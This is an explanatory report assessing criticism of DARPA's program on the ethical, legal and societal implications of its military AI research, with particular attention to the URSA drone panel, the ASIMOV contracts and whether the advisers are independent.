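# Criticism of DARPA's program on the ethical, legal and societal implications of its military AI research

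## What is DARPA's ELSI effort, and what are its critics' charges?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. Since 2023 it has been building an agency-wide effort to examine the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of the technologies it funds, including military artificial intelligence. In practice, the effort consists mostly of conversations in which an academic on a one-year appointment, or an outside expert, discusses with the people designing a research program what might follow if it succeeds. Critics of the Pentagon's work on AI ethics doubt that such measures restrain anyone, and some see them as a cover for building autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

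### How a DARPA program begins

The US government set up DARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the agency has since funded prototype stealth technology, miniature GPS devices and the protocols that made the internet possible. DARPA does little research in-house. It funds companies, universities and laboratories, which it calls "performers", through time-limited programs, and it starts about 50 of these programs a year, according to DARPA's podcast episode *Introducing ELSI* (2024).

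Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond and DARPA's first ELSI Visiting Scholar, describes how much each program depends on its program manager, who works in one of six technical offices for a two-year term that the agency sometimes extends to four. The manager picks the problem, sets the metrics for success, selects the performers, decides which designs go forward and oversees the handover to the armed services or to industry. In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, Crootof also points out that nobody at DARPA faces legal liability for these choices. She thinks that is correct as a matter of law, so she treats ELSI as a way of making people feel morally accountable.

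Every proposal for a program must answer eight questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, which take their name from George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s. Lightly paraphrased, they are:

1. What are you trying to do? (No jargon.)
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
3. What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
4. Who cares? If you succeed, what difference will it make?
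5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the midterm and final "exams" that will show success?

The list doesn't mention ethics or law, which can come up only if the manager takes a broad view of the questions about risks and about what difference success would make. Crootof's example is Principles of Undersea Magnetohydrodynamic Pumps (PUMP), a program on a drive that uses magnets to push a submarine silently through the water. Read narrowly, the question about risks covers engineering problems, such as magnetic fields that could be too weak or electrodes that could corrode. A broader reading includes harm to nearby sea life, detonated mines, and disturbance to whale song and to the migration of fish and birds. PUMP's manager had already spotted the environmental problem and planned research to measure it before Crootof arrived, so the example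 illustrates ELSI questions well but doesn't show that the new effort changed anything.

### The Visiting Scholar

The acronym ELSI comes from the Human Genome Project, whose American funders began paying for studies of this kind in 1990. DARPA had ELSI advisers in individual programs before it had an agency-wide effort. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) includes Safe Genes as a case. That program worked on countering the misuse of gene editing and also brought researchers and others together to draft a code of ethics for their field. URSA, a program on drones that help troops tell threats from civilians, also had an ELSI group.

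DARPA publicly began the agency-wide effort on 12 May 2023 with a request for information, *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023), which invited experts to submit papers of up to four pages on eight topics. These included frameworks for judging the risks of disruptive technologies, practical definitions of responsible oversight, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and what changes when a military technology reaches civilians or people outside the United States. DARPA offered no money for the papers, which were meant to inform a possible workshop. It was already hiring through its first advertisement for the post, *Visiting Scholar*, which was for a one-year pilot and had an application deadline a week before the papers were due.

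In both documents, DARPA lists ELSI's purposes as "guiding innovation, maximizing the potential application space", and easing dialogue with future users, the public and policymakers. It does not list stopping a program as one of them.

Crootof started around January 2024, in what Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, called the "Year of ELSI". At an event that July, covered in DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024), Tompkins gave her own reason for the effort. She said that policymakers often know too little about a new technology and so end up either living with it or banning it, and that DARPA programs should produce the information needed for more nuanced policy. She also acknowledged the limits of foresight, saying that the people around ARPANET, the agency's forerunner of the internet, anticipated online gaming but never imagined social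 media.

By mid-2024 DARPA was preparing to continue the pilot. In 2023 it had written that many of its new programs raise ELSI questions. In its advertisement for the 2025 post, the second notice titled *Visiting Scholar*, it wrote that all of them do. It also mentioned "ELSI Advisors" and an "ELSI Facilitator" who would work with the new scholar. In July 2024 DARPA was interviewing candidates for a successor to start that winter.

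No readily found announcement names a successor to Crootof, and it is unclear whether anyone holds the post in late 2026. In mid-2026 DARPA's research page, *Structured for innovation*, still said that program managers had the support of "our ELSI Visiting Scholar", without giving a name. This is weak evidence of whether the post was filled, since the page may have been out of date.

The leadership and organization around the post have since changed. In May 2025, DARPA (2025) announced that its new director was Stephen Winchell, a former chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to use AI in military intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* reported that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized the department's innovation offices under a single technology chief and gave DARPA the task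 of developing "military-unique" technology.

### An ELSI assessment, step by step

Crootof's main product was the ELSI assessment, a standard procedure that every new program was to go through. *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024) records her account of it when she was six months into the job. It remains the fullest public description, though it comes from the procedure's designer.

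The assessment takes place while a program is "predecisional", meaning that the manager is still deciding its structure, metrics and tests, and that staff may not yet discuss it in public. Each of the six technical offices prepares programs differently, and in mid-2024 Crootof was still working out where the assessment fitted best in each. Managers could also consult her outside the procedure, whether about a half-formed idea or a problem that had surfaced when the work was nearly done.

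The program team meets with an adviser, ideally an outside expert in the technology whom Crootof had trained to ask ELSI questions, and otherwise Crootof herself. The adviser first makes sure they understand the problem and the approaches the team has in mind. The adviser and the team then discuss the issues the program will face during its own lifetime. For instance, animal experiments are subject to regulations, and a medical wearable will one day need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which is easier to plan for at the start.

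After that comes an exercise in imagination. The group assumes that the program hits every technical milestone and that somebody deploys the result. Who are the users, and who else feels the effects? (The answer may be a whole industry.) Further out, how might the technology shift military strategy, what countermeasures would it provoke, and what training and supply lines would it need? Crootof's essay has a longer list of prompts for this stage:

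- What is the intended use, and what else might the technology enable?
- Where could errors and malfunctions come from?
- How might someone foreseeably misuse it, or turn it into a weapon?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the risks?
- What are the risks of *not* creating it?
- Are the benefits and risks marginal next to what existing technology already allows?

Comparison with existing technology matters a lot in judging AI programs. Kevin Frazier, the interviewer, brought up OPTIMA, a $78 million program to develop more efficient chips for AI. Some people think any such push is dangerous because China or Russia may see it as a move in an arms race, and Frazier asked whether ELSI advice comes early enough to question whether DARPA should start at all. Crootof replied that it can. She would approach the question by weighing what the program would add, for good and ill, to what others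 are already building, and what would follow from holding back. This approach will often favor going ahead, since somebody else is nearly always building something similar. Crootof writes in the essay that finding a harmful use "might scuttle a program", but she does not name a program that ended this way.

The adviser and the team then write up the conversation and their recommendations. Most of the recommendations Crootof described are modest, such as talking to the privacy and security staff, asking the general counsel about a legal distinction, or holding a workshop or setting up a standing group with people the technology would affect. Some would affect the program's design. For example, if a technology could help many people, the team might make a low price one of its measures of success. Crootof mentioned no power to block a program or insist on a change, and the manager still sets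 the metrics.

She also told Frazier that failure would mean staff thinking that "doing ELSI" is having one conversation, filling in the worksheet and ticking a box. Her larger aim was for everyone on a program, including performers, to keep raising ELSI questions throughout its life. She did not think that good design could prevent every accident, and in the essay she argues for a separate scheme to compensate civilians harmed by war.

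### The Pentagon's AI principles and its weapons directive

Two wider Pentagon policies are easy to confuse with ELSI advice, and published criticism more often has one of them in view.

In February 2020 the Defense Department formally adopted five ethical principles for AI (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). Military AI is to be responsible (people exercise appropriate judgment and answer for the results), equitable (developers try to limit unintended bias), traceable (staff understand how a system works and can audit it), reliable (it has defined uses and is tested for them) and governable (people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off). The principles apply to AI across the department, not only in research. Their standing in late 2026 is uncertain. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI, according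 to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy is only six pages long and the omission does not repeal the principles, but it does suggest that the current leadership gives them little weight.

Directive 3000.09 is narrower and has more force. Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in 2012, and the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added the ethical principles to the rules for new weapons programs but imposed no major new limits, and that officials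 can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, warning that an update that weakened safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether 90 days left time for proper analysis (Gallego, 2026). The new text was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has met it.

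Unlike both policies, ELSI advice is not binding. It also applies more widely, covering everything DARPA funds, from AI chips to ways of reusing waste, and it comes when a program is still only an idea. A team may finish its ELSI assessment years before anyone has a weapon to submit for review under Directive 3000.09, and many programs never lead to a weapon.

### The charges

Five charges come up against ethics work of this kind:

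- It is shallow: a conversation and a worksheet cannot get to the bottom of what a new military technology will do.
- It is only advisory, so a program manager who dislikes a recommendation can ignore it.
- The advisers are not independent, because they owe their role and their access to the agency whose programs they assess.
- It is not transparent, since outsiders cannot see what the advisers recommended or what became of it.
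- It is ethics-washing: the appearance of ethical care deflects criticism while the weapons work goes on as before.

Very little published criticism makes any of these charges against DARPA's ELSI effort by name. Some of it concerns single programs, such as ASIMOV, on measuring autonomous systems' ability to act ethically, or ITM, on aligning decision-making algorithms with trusted humans. Much of the rest concerns the Pentagon's general policies. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticizes the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, objecting that nobody has defined an "appropriate" level of human judgment or settled who decides. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes secrecy about reviews under the same directive. The phrase "ethics-washing" comes from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist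 who studies AI in warfare. Three years before DARPA advertised for its first ELSI scholar, she told Fortune (2020) she worried that the Pentagon's five principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project".

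## Does ELSI advice change what DARPA builds?

The criticism that ELSI work is shallow rests first on how little time each program can get. DARPA starts about 50 new programs a year, or about one a week, so a single Visiting Scholar who did nothing else could give each one roughly five working days. Crootof also had to design the assessment procedure.

She responds that the work was never meant to fall on one person. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, she said that the outside consultants she had trained could ask questions she would never have known to ask. She compared this to the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every layer of defense has holes but the holes rarely line up. She didn't say how many consultants there were or how many programs they had covered, so it's hard to tell how much they make up for the limits of relying on one person.

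To avoid the box-ticking she feared, Crootof wanted asking ELSI questions to become a habit throughout a program's life, because the answers change. A working prototype, for example, may differ from what the team imagined, which settles some questions and raises new ones. But DARPA's rapid turnover of managers and scholars makes the habit hard to keep up, since somebody has to keep teaching it to newcomers. Crootof still thinks the turnover is good for DARPA, because new people bring fresh approaches. When she raised a risk with managers, they usually either said they had a plan for it or said they hadn't thought of it and started taking notes. That suggests the conversations had some substance, though only her side of them is public.

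### Who decides

ELSI advisers make recommendations, but the program manager decides whether to follow them. Nothing in DARPA's or Crootof's public descriptions of the effort indicates that advisers can stop or delay a program, or that managers must explain why they rejected advice. No program is publicly known to have ended because of ELSI advice, though Crootof thinks it could happen. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because staff may not discuss programs that are still taking shape. If a manager dropped an idea after an awkward conversation with an adviser, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

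Some critics think the problem is how much freedom managers have. They worry that people who can move so fast will leave ethical discussion behind. The Regulatory Review's *Does DARPA's Legal Structure Lead to Ethical Lapses?* (2022) describes a "flat" agency of 220 government employees, around 100 of them program managers, with special hiring powers, steady funding and little supervision. Its examples, which include brain implants for soldiers and fighter planes flown by AI, show that DARPA works on contentious technology, but the article doesn't trace any particular lapse to the agency's structure. It also wrongly calls DARPA an independent agency whose head the president has limited power to remove. DARPA is part of the Defense Department.

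Still, the basic point about discretion is sound, and it applies to ELSI because the manager decides how much of even good advice to follow. That discretion can also help, since a manager who wants an ethics panel can have one running before the first contract is signed, as happened with URSA.

Managers also don't have to worry about legal liability. Crootof thinks DARPA staff are rightly free of it because they lack the guilty state of mind that criminal law requires and are too remote from the harm. DARPA doesn't control how the armed services use a technology, though it can recommend rules of engagement and have designers build systems that record how operators make decisions.

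Crootof therefore distinguishes two kinds of accountability. Moral accountability, which ELSI work is meant to foster, belongs to the "front end", while a technology is being designed. Legal accountability belongs to the "back end", after something has gone wrong, and she sees a gap in the law there. If an AI system kills civilians by accident, nobody has committed a crime, and if the attack broke no rule of war, no state is responsible either. Some scholars would extend the doctrine of command responsibility to cover negligent commanders, buyers and developers. Crootof opposes this because it could further discredit international criminal law and would still not cover many unintended deaths.

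The compensation scheme that she favors instead doesn't exist, so for now ELSI advice has to work without it. A manager can ignore an ELSI recommendation without risking a lawsuit, though the risks still include a bad conscience, a worse product or a scandal.

### URSA and the abandoned comparison

The best evidence that advice can change a technology comes from the drone program URSA. Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* reported in March 2019 that the program's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, wanted to reproduce a military traffic checkpoint "in the wild". Soldiers at a checkpoint learn about a driver's intentions by seeing whether the vehicle slows down for a sign or a flare. An URSA drone would approach an unknown person, deliver a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and watch the response. It might do this several times before sending video,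 location and the person's reactions to a human. People would make the final decision on whether to escalate, according to DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*.

Root told FCW, in *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, that "we could absolutely make the situation worse". He said that someone who throws a rock at a drone may just be having a bad day, and that the program might end up terrorizing the population.

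The ethics panel began meeting before DARPA had signed any contracts. Its lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics met every quarter and gave written technical guidance. In December 2018 and January 2019, DARPA awarded a combined $22.6 million to four contractors: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems Co., SRI International and Soar Technology (SoarTech). DARPA planned to keep about two of them after an 18-month first phase.

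A team at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, ran the ethics work. Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, an article that DARPA funded, set out what the team had learned. Much of it is quite concrete:

- The laws of war treat an unidentified person as a civilian. A system that is unsure about someone must therefore check with its operator before doing anything that might cause disproportionate harm, and designers have to leave the operator enough time to answer.
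- Developers should describe in plain language what the system will do in the field, and keep a separate paper trail on legal and ethical risks, including likely points of failure.
- They should look for bias in the training data, and also in the way the system presents its findings, which can bias the operator.
- Where nobody knows whether a component is reliable, decision-makers should pay for research to find out. One such gap was how well AI recognizes certain kinds of human behavior from images.

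Crootof's list of the advisers' requests overlaps with this. They wanted a more explainable and transparent system, with a more intuitive interface that was less likely to bias its user. She writes that the performers changed their designs, and that operators ended up with more information and options than they would otherwise have had.

In the 2024 interview, Crootof said that DARPA had planned, without telling the advisers, to compare one track of development that used their recommendations with another that did not. DARPA dropped the comparison because the performers on both tracks wanted the advice, which they regarded as good engineering. She said that the performer that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet every technical target and go on to the next phase, and that the program stayed on schedule.

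Crootof doesn't name the program in the interview, but it was almost certainly URSA. Her essay names URSA and reports the same reaction from its engineers. Her faculty profile, the University of Richmond School of Law's *Rebecca Crootof*, lists her as a consultant from 2018 to 2024 to the division of the Institute for Defense Analyses where Daniels and Williams worked. The outcome matches as well. Kitware, a software company on SoarTech's team, announced that this team was the only one DARPA chose for the second phase. (Kitware counts three teams in the first phase, where FCW listed four performers. One may have dropped out early.)

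The performers' behavior is the strongest evidence here. They were competing for a place in the next phase and had good reason to refuse advice that would slow them down, but they took it. So the claim that ELSI advice never leads to action is false, at least for this program.

The evidence linking advice to success is much weaker. There were only three or four teams, and no control group remained. The best engineers may also have been the quickest to see the value of a suggestion, or the team furthest ahead may have had the most time to act on one. Crootof gives no figures for how much advice each team took. She was also on the panel, and she gave this account while running an effort that it supports.

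URSA was an easy case, too. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons who was one of the advisers, told Defense One he was surprised that DARPA had picked it for this approach, because it didn't seem to raise many difficult questions. A clearer interface helps soldiers, civilians and contractors alike. The test would have been harder if the panel had concluded that no machine could judge hostile intent well enough to justify the harm of drones confronting civilians. Daniels and Williams came close to this problem when they noted how little anyone knew about recognizing behavior from images, but they proposed more research, which a program can accept without giving anything up. We therefore can't learn from URSA what happens when ethical advice conflicts with the mission, especially when the objection is that a weapon should not exist.

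URSA is also difficult to use as a defense of the agency-wide effort because it had a standing panel that met for months and gave written guidance, whereas the assessment Crootof designed for every program may be a single conversation. The other two examples in DARPA's *Integrating ELSI* (2024), Safe Genes and ITM, also had experts advising throughout the program. These cases are good evidence for attaching a group of advisers to a program, but they provide little evidence about the lighter procedure most programs would get.

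Crootof's other examples have a similar weakness. In her essay, she cites Intrinsic Cognitive Security as a concern that led to new research. The program aims to protect augmented-reality headsets from attacks that could make the wearer sick or corrupt their data. In the interview, she said it was already under way when she arrived, and that its manager had never thought of it as an ELSI program until she called it one. DARPA evidently does fund work on preventing harm, but it didn't need an ELSI adviser to start this program.

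### What the National Academies recommended in 2014

A decade earlier, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had convened a committee on these questions at DARPA's request and expense. Its report, *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security*, edited by Chameau, Ballhaus and Lin, came out in 2014. A commentary in InsideSources described the report as a welcome sign that "DARPA wants to own the ethics", and said that the agency's deputy director had attended a two-day workshop on putting its advice into practice. But in 2019 Root was still describing ethics advice at the start of a program as new, and the agency-wide effort began only in 2023.

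The last chapter of the National Academies' report, *Findings and Recommendations*, has five recommendations, and the second contains five processes. The table compares them with what DARPA and Crootof have described in public.

| Recommendation | DARPA's practice |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Leaders publicly commit to ELSI and make someone accountable for it | Tompkins declared a "Year of ELSI" in 2024. It is unclear who answers for ELSI in late 2026. |
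| 2a. Screen every project, starting from concerns that applicants list in their proposals | Every new program was to have an assessment. Crootof describes no such duty for applicants. |
| 2b. Review the projects that raise concerns | The adviser and the program team write recommendations together. Crootof mentions no separate review. |
| 2c. Keep monitoring projects and correct course | Crootof urged this on everyone, but only the early assessment was standard. |
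| 2d. Engage the public as needed | DARPA asked for papers in 2023. Advisers can suggest workshops or standing groups. |
| 2e. Review the ELSI process itself from time to time | Crootof expected each new scholar to keep what worked and scrap the rest. |
| 3. Educate program managers | They learn through conversations with advisers. Crootof describes no formal course. |
| 4. Build outside expertise | DARPA has used a visiting scholar, trained consultants and program panels. |
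| 5. Universities and other research institutions help their own researchers | This one is outside DARPA's control. |

DARPA comes closest to following the committee's advice in its use of outside experts. The committee suggested bringing them in full-time for one or two years, roughly the post Crootof held. DARPA falls furthest short on review. In the committee's worked example, one person screens all the proposals and sends the worrying ones to a panel of agency staff, which can call in outsiders. The panel may recommend changes, recommend against funding, or refer the matter to higher authorities in the agency. Even this panel has no veto, but it is separate from the people who want the program to go ahead and can take a dispute to officials above them.

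The committee had a similar idea about accountability. It pointed to companies in high-risk industries, where a project's quality engineer reports both to the project manager and to a head of quality elsewhere in the firm, and is expected to "blow the whistle" if the project cuts corners. Crootof's position was a little like this, since her University of Richmond School of Law profile also lists her as special assistant to DARPA's director. Neither she nor DARPA has described a formal route for an adviser to appeal a manager's decision.

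DARPA compares better with the report's advice on scale. The committee expected most projects to raise no new issues, and thought that screening would rarely if ever need one employee's full time. It wanted a "light footprint" and warned, much as Crootof did ten years later, that good policies can decay into checklists. By the committee's standard, one scholar is enough to screen 50 programs a year. But the few programs with serious problems need far more than a week of someone's attention, and there is no sign of a standing body that provides it.

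The committee also recommended keeping a record of past ELSI problems and how the agency dealt with them, because an agency with high turnover loses that knowledge as people leave. One useful case for such a record is DARPA's Policy Analysis Market, a plan to predict political events by letting people trade on them. It collapsed after the public objected that it might reward people for carrying out terrorist acts. The committee thought a promising method had therefore gone without a proper trial.

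### Forecasting the harm

*How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), a response by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress to a DARPA request for ideas, proposes that the agency quantify the risks of programs that are still proposals. DARPA would first consult widely about what might go wrong. Forecasters would then estimate how likely an adversary is to misuse, steal or copy the technology within a given time, and how much damage would follow. Security experts and "red teams", whose job is to attack a plan, would check the reasoning. DARPA could use the results to decide whether to go ahead, or to develop a defense before the weapon it defends against.

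The think tank considered assigning the forecasting to a dedicated team, DARPA's existing Tech Council, or the program managers themselves. It warned that managers might feel pressure to play down the risks of projects they champion. The same concern applies equally to ELSI assessments, because the manager's own team helps write the recommendations. The think tank also proposed additions to the Heilmeier questions, including how quickly an adversary could develop the same technology and what kinds of risk are allowable for the project. If the second question were answered in writing in advance, an adviser could hold the manager to the answer.

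The limits of forecasting matter a lot at DARPA. The National Academies committee found that people have a poor record of predicting where technologies lead, especially from basic research. The Institute for Progress suggested concentrating on short-range questions that will be settled while the forecasters are still in their jobs, so that they can learn from their mistakes. It also suggested using their record on those questions to judge how far to trust the longer-range forecasts. This is sensible, but skill at predicting next year's milestones may not carry over to predicting how armies will use a technology in 20 years. Crootof's assessment includes the question of how someone might misuse a technology, but she doesn't mention probabilities in her public accounts of it.

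*How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies* (2023), the think tank's second reply, argues that private companies now do so much AI and biotechnology research that DARPA has less control over both fields. It recommends that the agency fund safety work that competing firms neglect, such as protecting language models against cyberattack and espionage, and help companies adopt the results. DARPA could do this without turning down any program it already wants, so the request is easier to accept than one that asks a manager to give up a program.

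## How independent are the advisers, and what can outsiders check?

DARPA picks its advisers, and those who hope for more work have a reason, as program managers do, to play down a program's risks. To judge how independent the advisers are, an outsider would want to know who appoints and pays them, how long they stay, who chooses what they review, whether they may publish, and whether anyone outside DARPA gets their advice. The table gives the answers that DARPA and its advisers have made public.

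| Test | Visiting Scholar | ELSI group for one program | Outside consultant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints them? | DARPA | A nonprofit contractor ran URSA's group. DARPA planned a contractor-led group for ASIMOV. | Crootof trained them and brought them in |
| Who pays? | Not stated | DARPA funds the work | Not stated |
| How long do they stay? | One year | Potentially the whole program | As particular programs need them |
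| Who chooses what they review? | DARPA: every new program was to have an assessment | DARPA sets the group's tasks | DARPA matches them to programs |
| May they publish? | Crootof did, in a personal capacity | Some have | Not stated |
| Who outside DARPA gets the advice? | Nobody, as far as is known | The performers | Nobody, as far as is known |

### The terms of the job

The Visiting Scholar works inside DARPA. In 2023, the agency advertised for a mid-career professional to work full-time for a year at its offices in Arlington, Virginia. Only US citizens who could get and keep a security clearance were eligible, which ruled out foreign academics and meant that the scholar's place depended on the government's continued trust. DARPA promised the chance to "conduct independent research" but didn't explain who would choose the topics or whether staff would review the results. DARPA's 2025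 advertisement had much the same terms. Neither advertisement gives a salary or specifies whether the agency or the scholar's university pays it.

The post is limited to one year, and Crootof had a professorship to go back to, so her career didn't depend on pleasing DARPA. But once scholars leave, they can do little about a manager who ignores their advice. DARPA also advertised the post as a way to make connections across its network, and a scholar who hopes for grants or consulting work from that network has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

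Crootof did publish an essay while in the post, under a note that she was writing in a personal capacity and was not authorized to speak for DARPA. In it she repeated her case for compensating civilians, which goes well beyond anything DARPA has proposed. The essay is otherwise friendly to the agency and doesn't criticize any of its programs. She may have found little to criticize, or may have thought her doubts would do more good if she raised them in private. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, she said she had been given remarkable freedom to define the job, and that she was there to improve programs, not as an adversary.

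The groups attached to single programs are further from the agency, though not always by much. DARPA's solicitation *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) describes the planned ELSI group as both "independent" and "contractor-led". DARPA would recruit the group separately from the companies it was to advise, so those companies would not choose their own advisers. The group also had some influence on paper, since DARPA wanted its agreement, and that of military operators, on how to define one of the program's three metrics. But the contractor leading the group would still work for DARPA.

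DARPA added that it did not intend to request a formal advisory committee for ASIMOV. Federal law requires such committees to have a balanced membership. They must also meet in public and make their papers available, with exceptions for secret and other sensitive matters. A panel run by a contractor can usually avoid these requirements.

DARPA had called this kind of panel "independent" before. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* reports that the agency required managers of its neuroscience programs to engage an independent ELSI panel at the start of a project. The managers therefore brought in the reviewers of their own programs.

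DARPA has also paid for advice that was much more independent. It funded the National Academies' 2014 report, but the Academies' own governing board approved the project, and according to Chameau and colleagues, the committee's members were chosen for their expertise and with regard for balance. The recommendations are public, including the ones DARPA hasn't followed. An adviser's independence therefore depends less on whether DARPA pays than on who picks the advisers and who controls what they publish.

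### Skeptics with access

DARPA's best defense against the charge is its choice of advisers. Crootof had spent about a decade studying new technology and the law, particularly who is accountable for accidents in war. She had also co-written a critique of the tendency to add a human overseer to an automated system and treat the problem as solved. In her essay, she jokes that others have described her outlook as that of a "skeptical, progress-hating monster".

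Paul Scharre, who advised on URSA, was happy for machines to present facts to people, but told Defense One that he was "less comfortable with the role of automation in judgments". He added that machines weren't very good at questions such as whether a person is a combatant. The choice of these two advisers suggests that DARPA wanted more than reassurance.

Insiders can also act sooner. DARPA has usually settled a program's goals, tests and schedule by the time it publishes a solicitation. The ASIMOV solicitation, for example, already had numerical targets for both phases. An adviser who sees the program months earlier can still argue about what to measure. Outside critics are free to say anything, but they often hear of a program too late to change its design. This is a strong argument for having insiders, but it doesn't explain why only insiders should see the advice.

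The advisers' backgrounds are also narrower than their public doubts might suggest. Scharre and Barnes know the subject well, but both come from the defense establishment. Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Paul Scharre Bio* (2023). The Peace Research Institute Oslo's undated profile, *David M. Barnes*, describes Barnes as a "DARPA Senior AI Ethics Advisor," a colonel and the chief AI ethics officer of the Army's AI task force.

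Few of the advisers' names are public, and none of those named is known to support a ban on autonomous weapons. This doesn't show that DARPA has excluded supporters of a ban, because most members of the ELSI groups are unnamed and it is unclear whether DARPA has ever invited a supporter or whether one would accept. An adviser who believes that a weapon should not exist may have little to offer a team trying to improve it, but would be the most likely to raise the objection that the people running URSA never had to face.

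### Weapons makers and the ASIMOV contracts

The published criticism closest to this charge is about contractors rather than the ELSI advisers. The contractors work on ASIMOV, DARPA's program to measure how ethically autonomous weapons can perform. DARPA (2024) named seven contract recipients in December 2024: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. RTX, formerly Raytheon, is one of the world's largest weapons makers, and Lockheed Martin and Saab also make weapons.

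A philosopher from a team that DARPA had turned down mocked the idea of DARPA paying Raytheon to work out the ethics of AI weapons that Raytheon was going to make. "It's kind of an Onion headline," the philosopher told The New Republic, referring to the satirical newspaper. The magazine asked Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had not applied, whether it worried him that contractors might decide the ethical terms for their own weapons. "I mean, they do anyway," he said. Asaro opposes these weapons and is vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, as ICRAC (2025) told a United Nations meeting.

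The rejected applicant exaggerated in calling RTX's award a "huge grant". The New Republic reported that DARPA had requested $5 million for the program and then $22 million for 2025, and that it had split the work into small, partial awards. DARPA's announcement doesn't give each award's size. The agency had written in the solicitation, before it saw any proposals, that it expected to make several awards and might drop some performers after the first year. The split therefore doesn't support the magazine's suggestion that DARPA's leaders might have thought the research was a dead end.

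But a company that sells autonomous weapons has a conflict of interest in this work. Each performer has to break the Pentagon's five AI principles down into things that a test can measure, so the company is helping to write a test that its own products may one day have to pass. It could bias the test without being dishonest, by measuring what its engineers already know how to do well.

DARPA's criteria for choosing between proposals did little to guard against this. They covered scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission, and realistic costs and schedules, but not whether a bidder had weapons to sell. When judging relevance, DARPA gave bidders credit for being able to move the technology into research, industrial or military use, which large defense contractors are well placed to do.

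The program's structure offers more protection. A government team judges the contractors' benchmarks and can test them with its own scenarios and algorithms. The algorithms must be open enough for the team to inspect, and ASIMOV doesn't pay anyone to develop them. The team consists of DARPA, government testing and modeling specialists, and the armed services, so it is independent of the contractors but not of the Pentagon.

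The award to the University of New South Wales is further evidence that DARPA didn't leave ethics to the arms industry. Deane-Peter Baker, of the university's School of Humanities and Social Sciences in Canberra, leads the project, which includes legal scholars in Sydney and psychologists, engineers and life scientists at Arizona State University. According to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, the team aims to evaluate whether particular systems are ethically ready for the battlefield, whereas international discussion had stayed general. The team has no weapons to sell, but it is connected to defense through a partnership between the two universities and King's College London, which supports the project and promotes the shared defense priorities of Australia, Britain and the United States.

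One of the seven recipients is a university, which is roughly in line with DARPA's usual spending. The Congressional Research Service calculated that industry did 62% of the agency's research in the 2020 fiscal year, by value, and universities 18%. DARPA seems to have handled the ethics of weapons much as it handles other engineering problems. That approach is reasonable for getting working software but weaker for deciding what counts as ethical, because the choice of people affects the answer.

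Asaro's reply suggests that whether people outside the Pentagon can read the results is a better test of the awards than which contractors received them. If weapons makers already settle these questions in private, getting them to write down their criteria for outsiders to read could be an improvement.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see very little of the advice. No completed ELSI assessment appears to be public, even in redacted form, nor does a count of how many DARPA has done.

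The membership of the program groups is almost as hard to establish. DARPA announced that a "robust advisory group of diverse stakeholders" was guiding ASIMOV, but it didn't name the members, and no list appears to be available elsewhere. DARPA has disclosed a little more about ITM. For its 2024 podcast episode *When should machines decide?*, it listed nine outside guests and their employers, which included RTX BBN, SoarTech, the Institute for Defense Analyses and a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security. It described the guests collectively as performers and ELSI advisers, so readers can't tell who built the technology and who advised on its ethics.

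The record is better for recommendations. Daniels and Williams published the general lessons of URSA, and Crootof described some of the changes that followed. DARPA links to papers from Safe Genes, its gene-editing program, on explaining gene drives to the public and on involving communities in the control of disease-carrying insects, and to two publications on codes of conduct. These are useful to other researchers, but they don't show which recommendations a manager turned down, and an outsider would need to know that to judge whether the advice had any influence.

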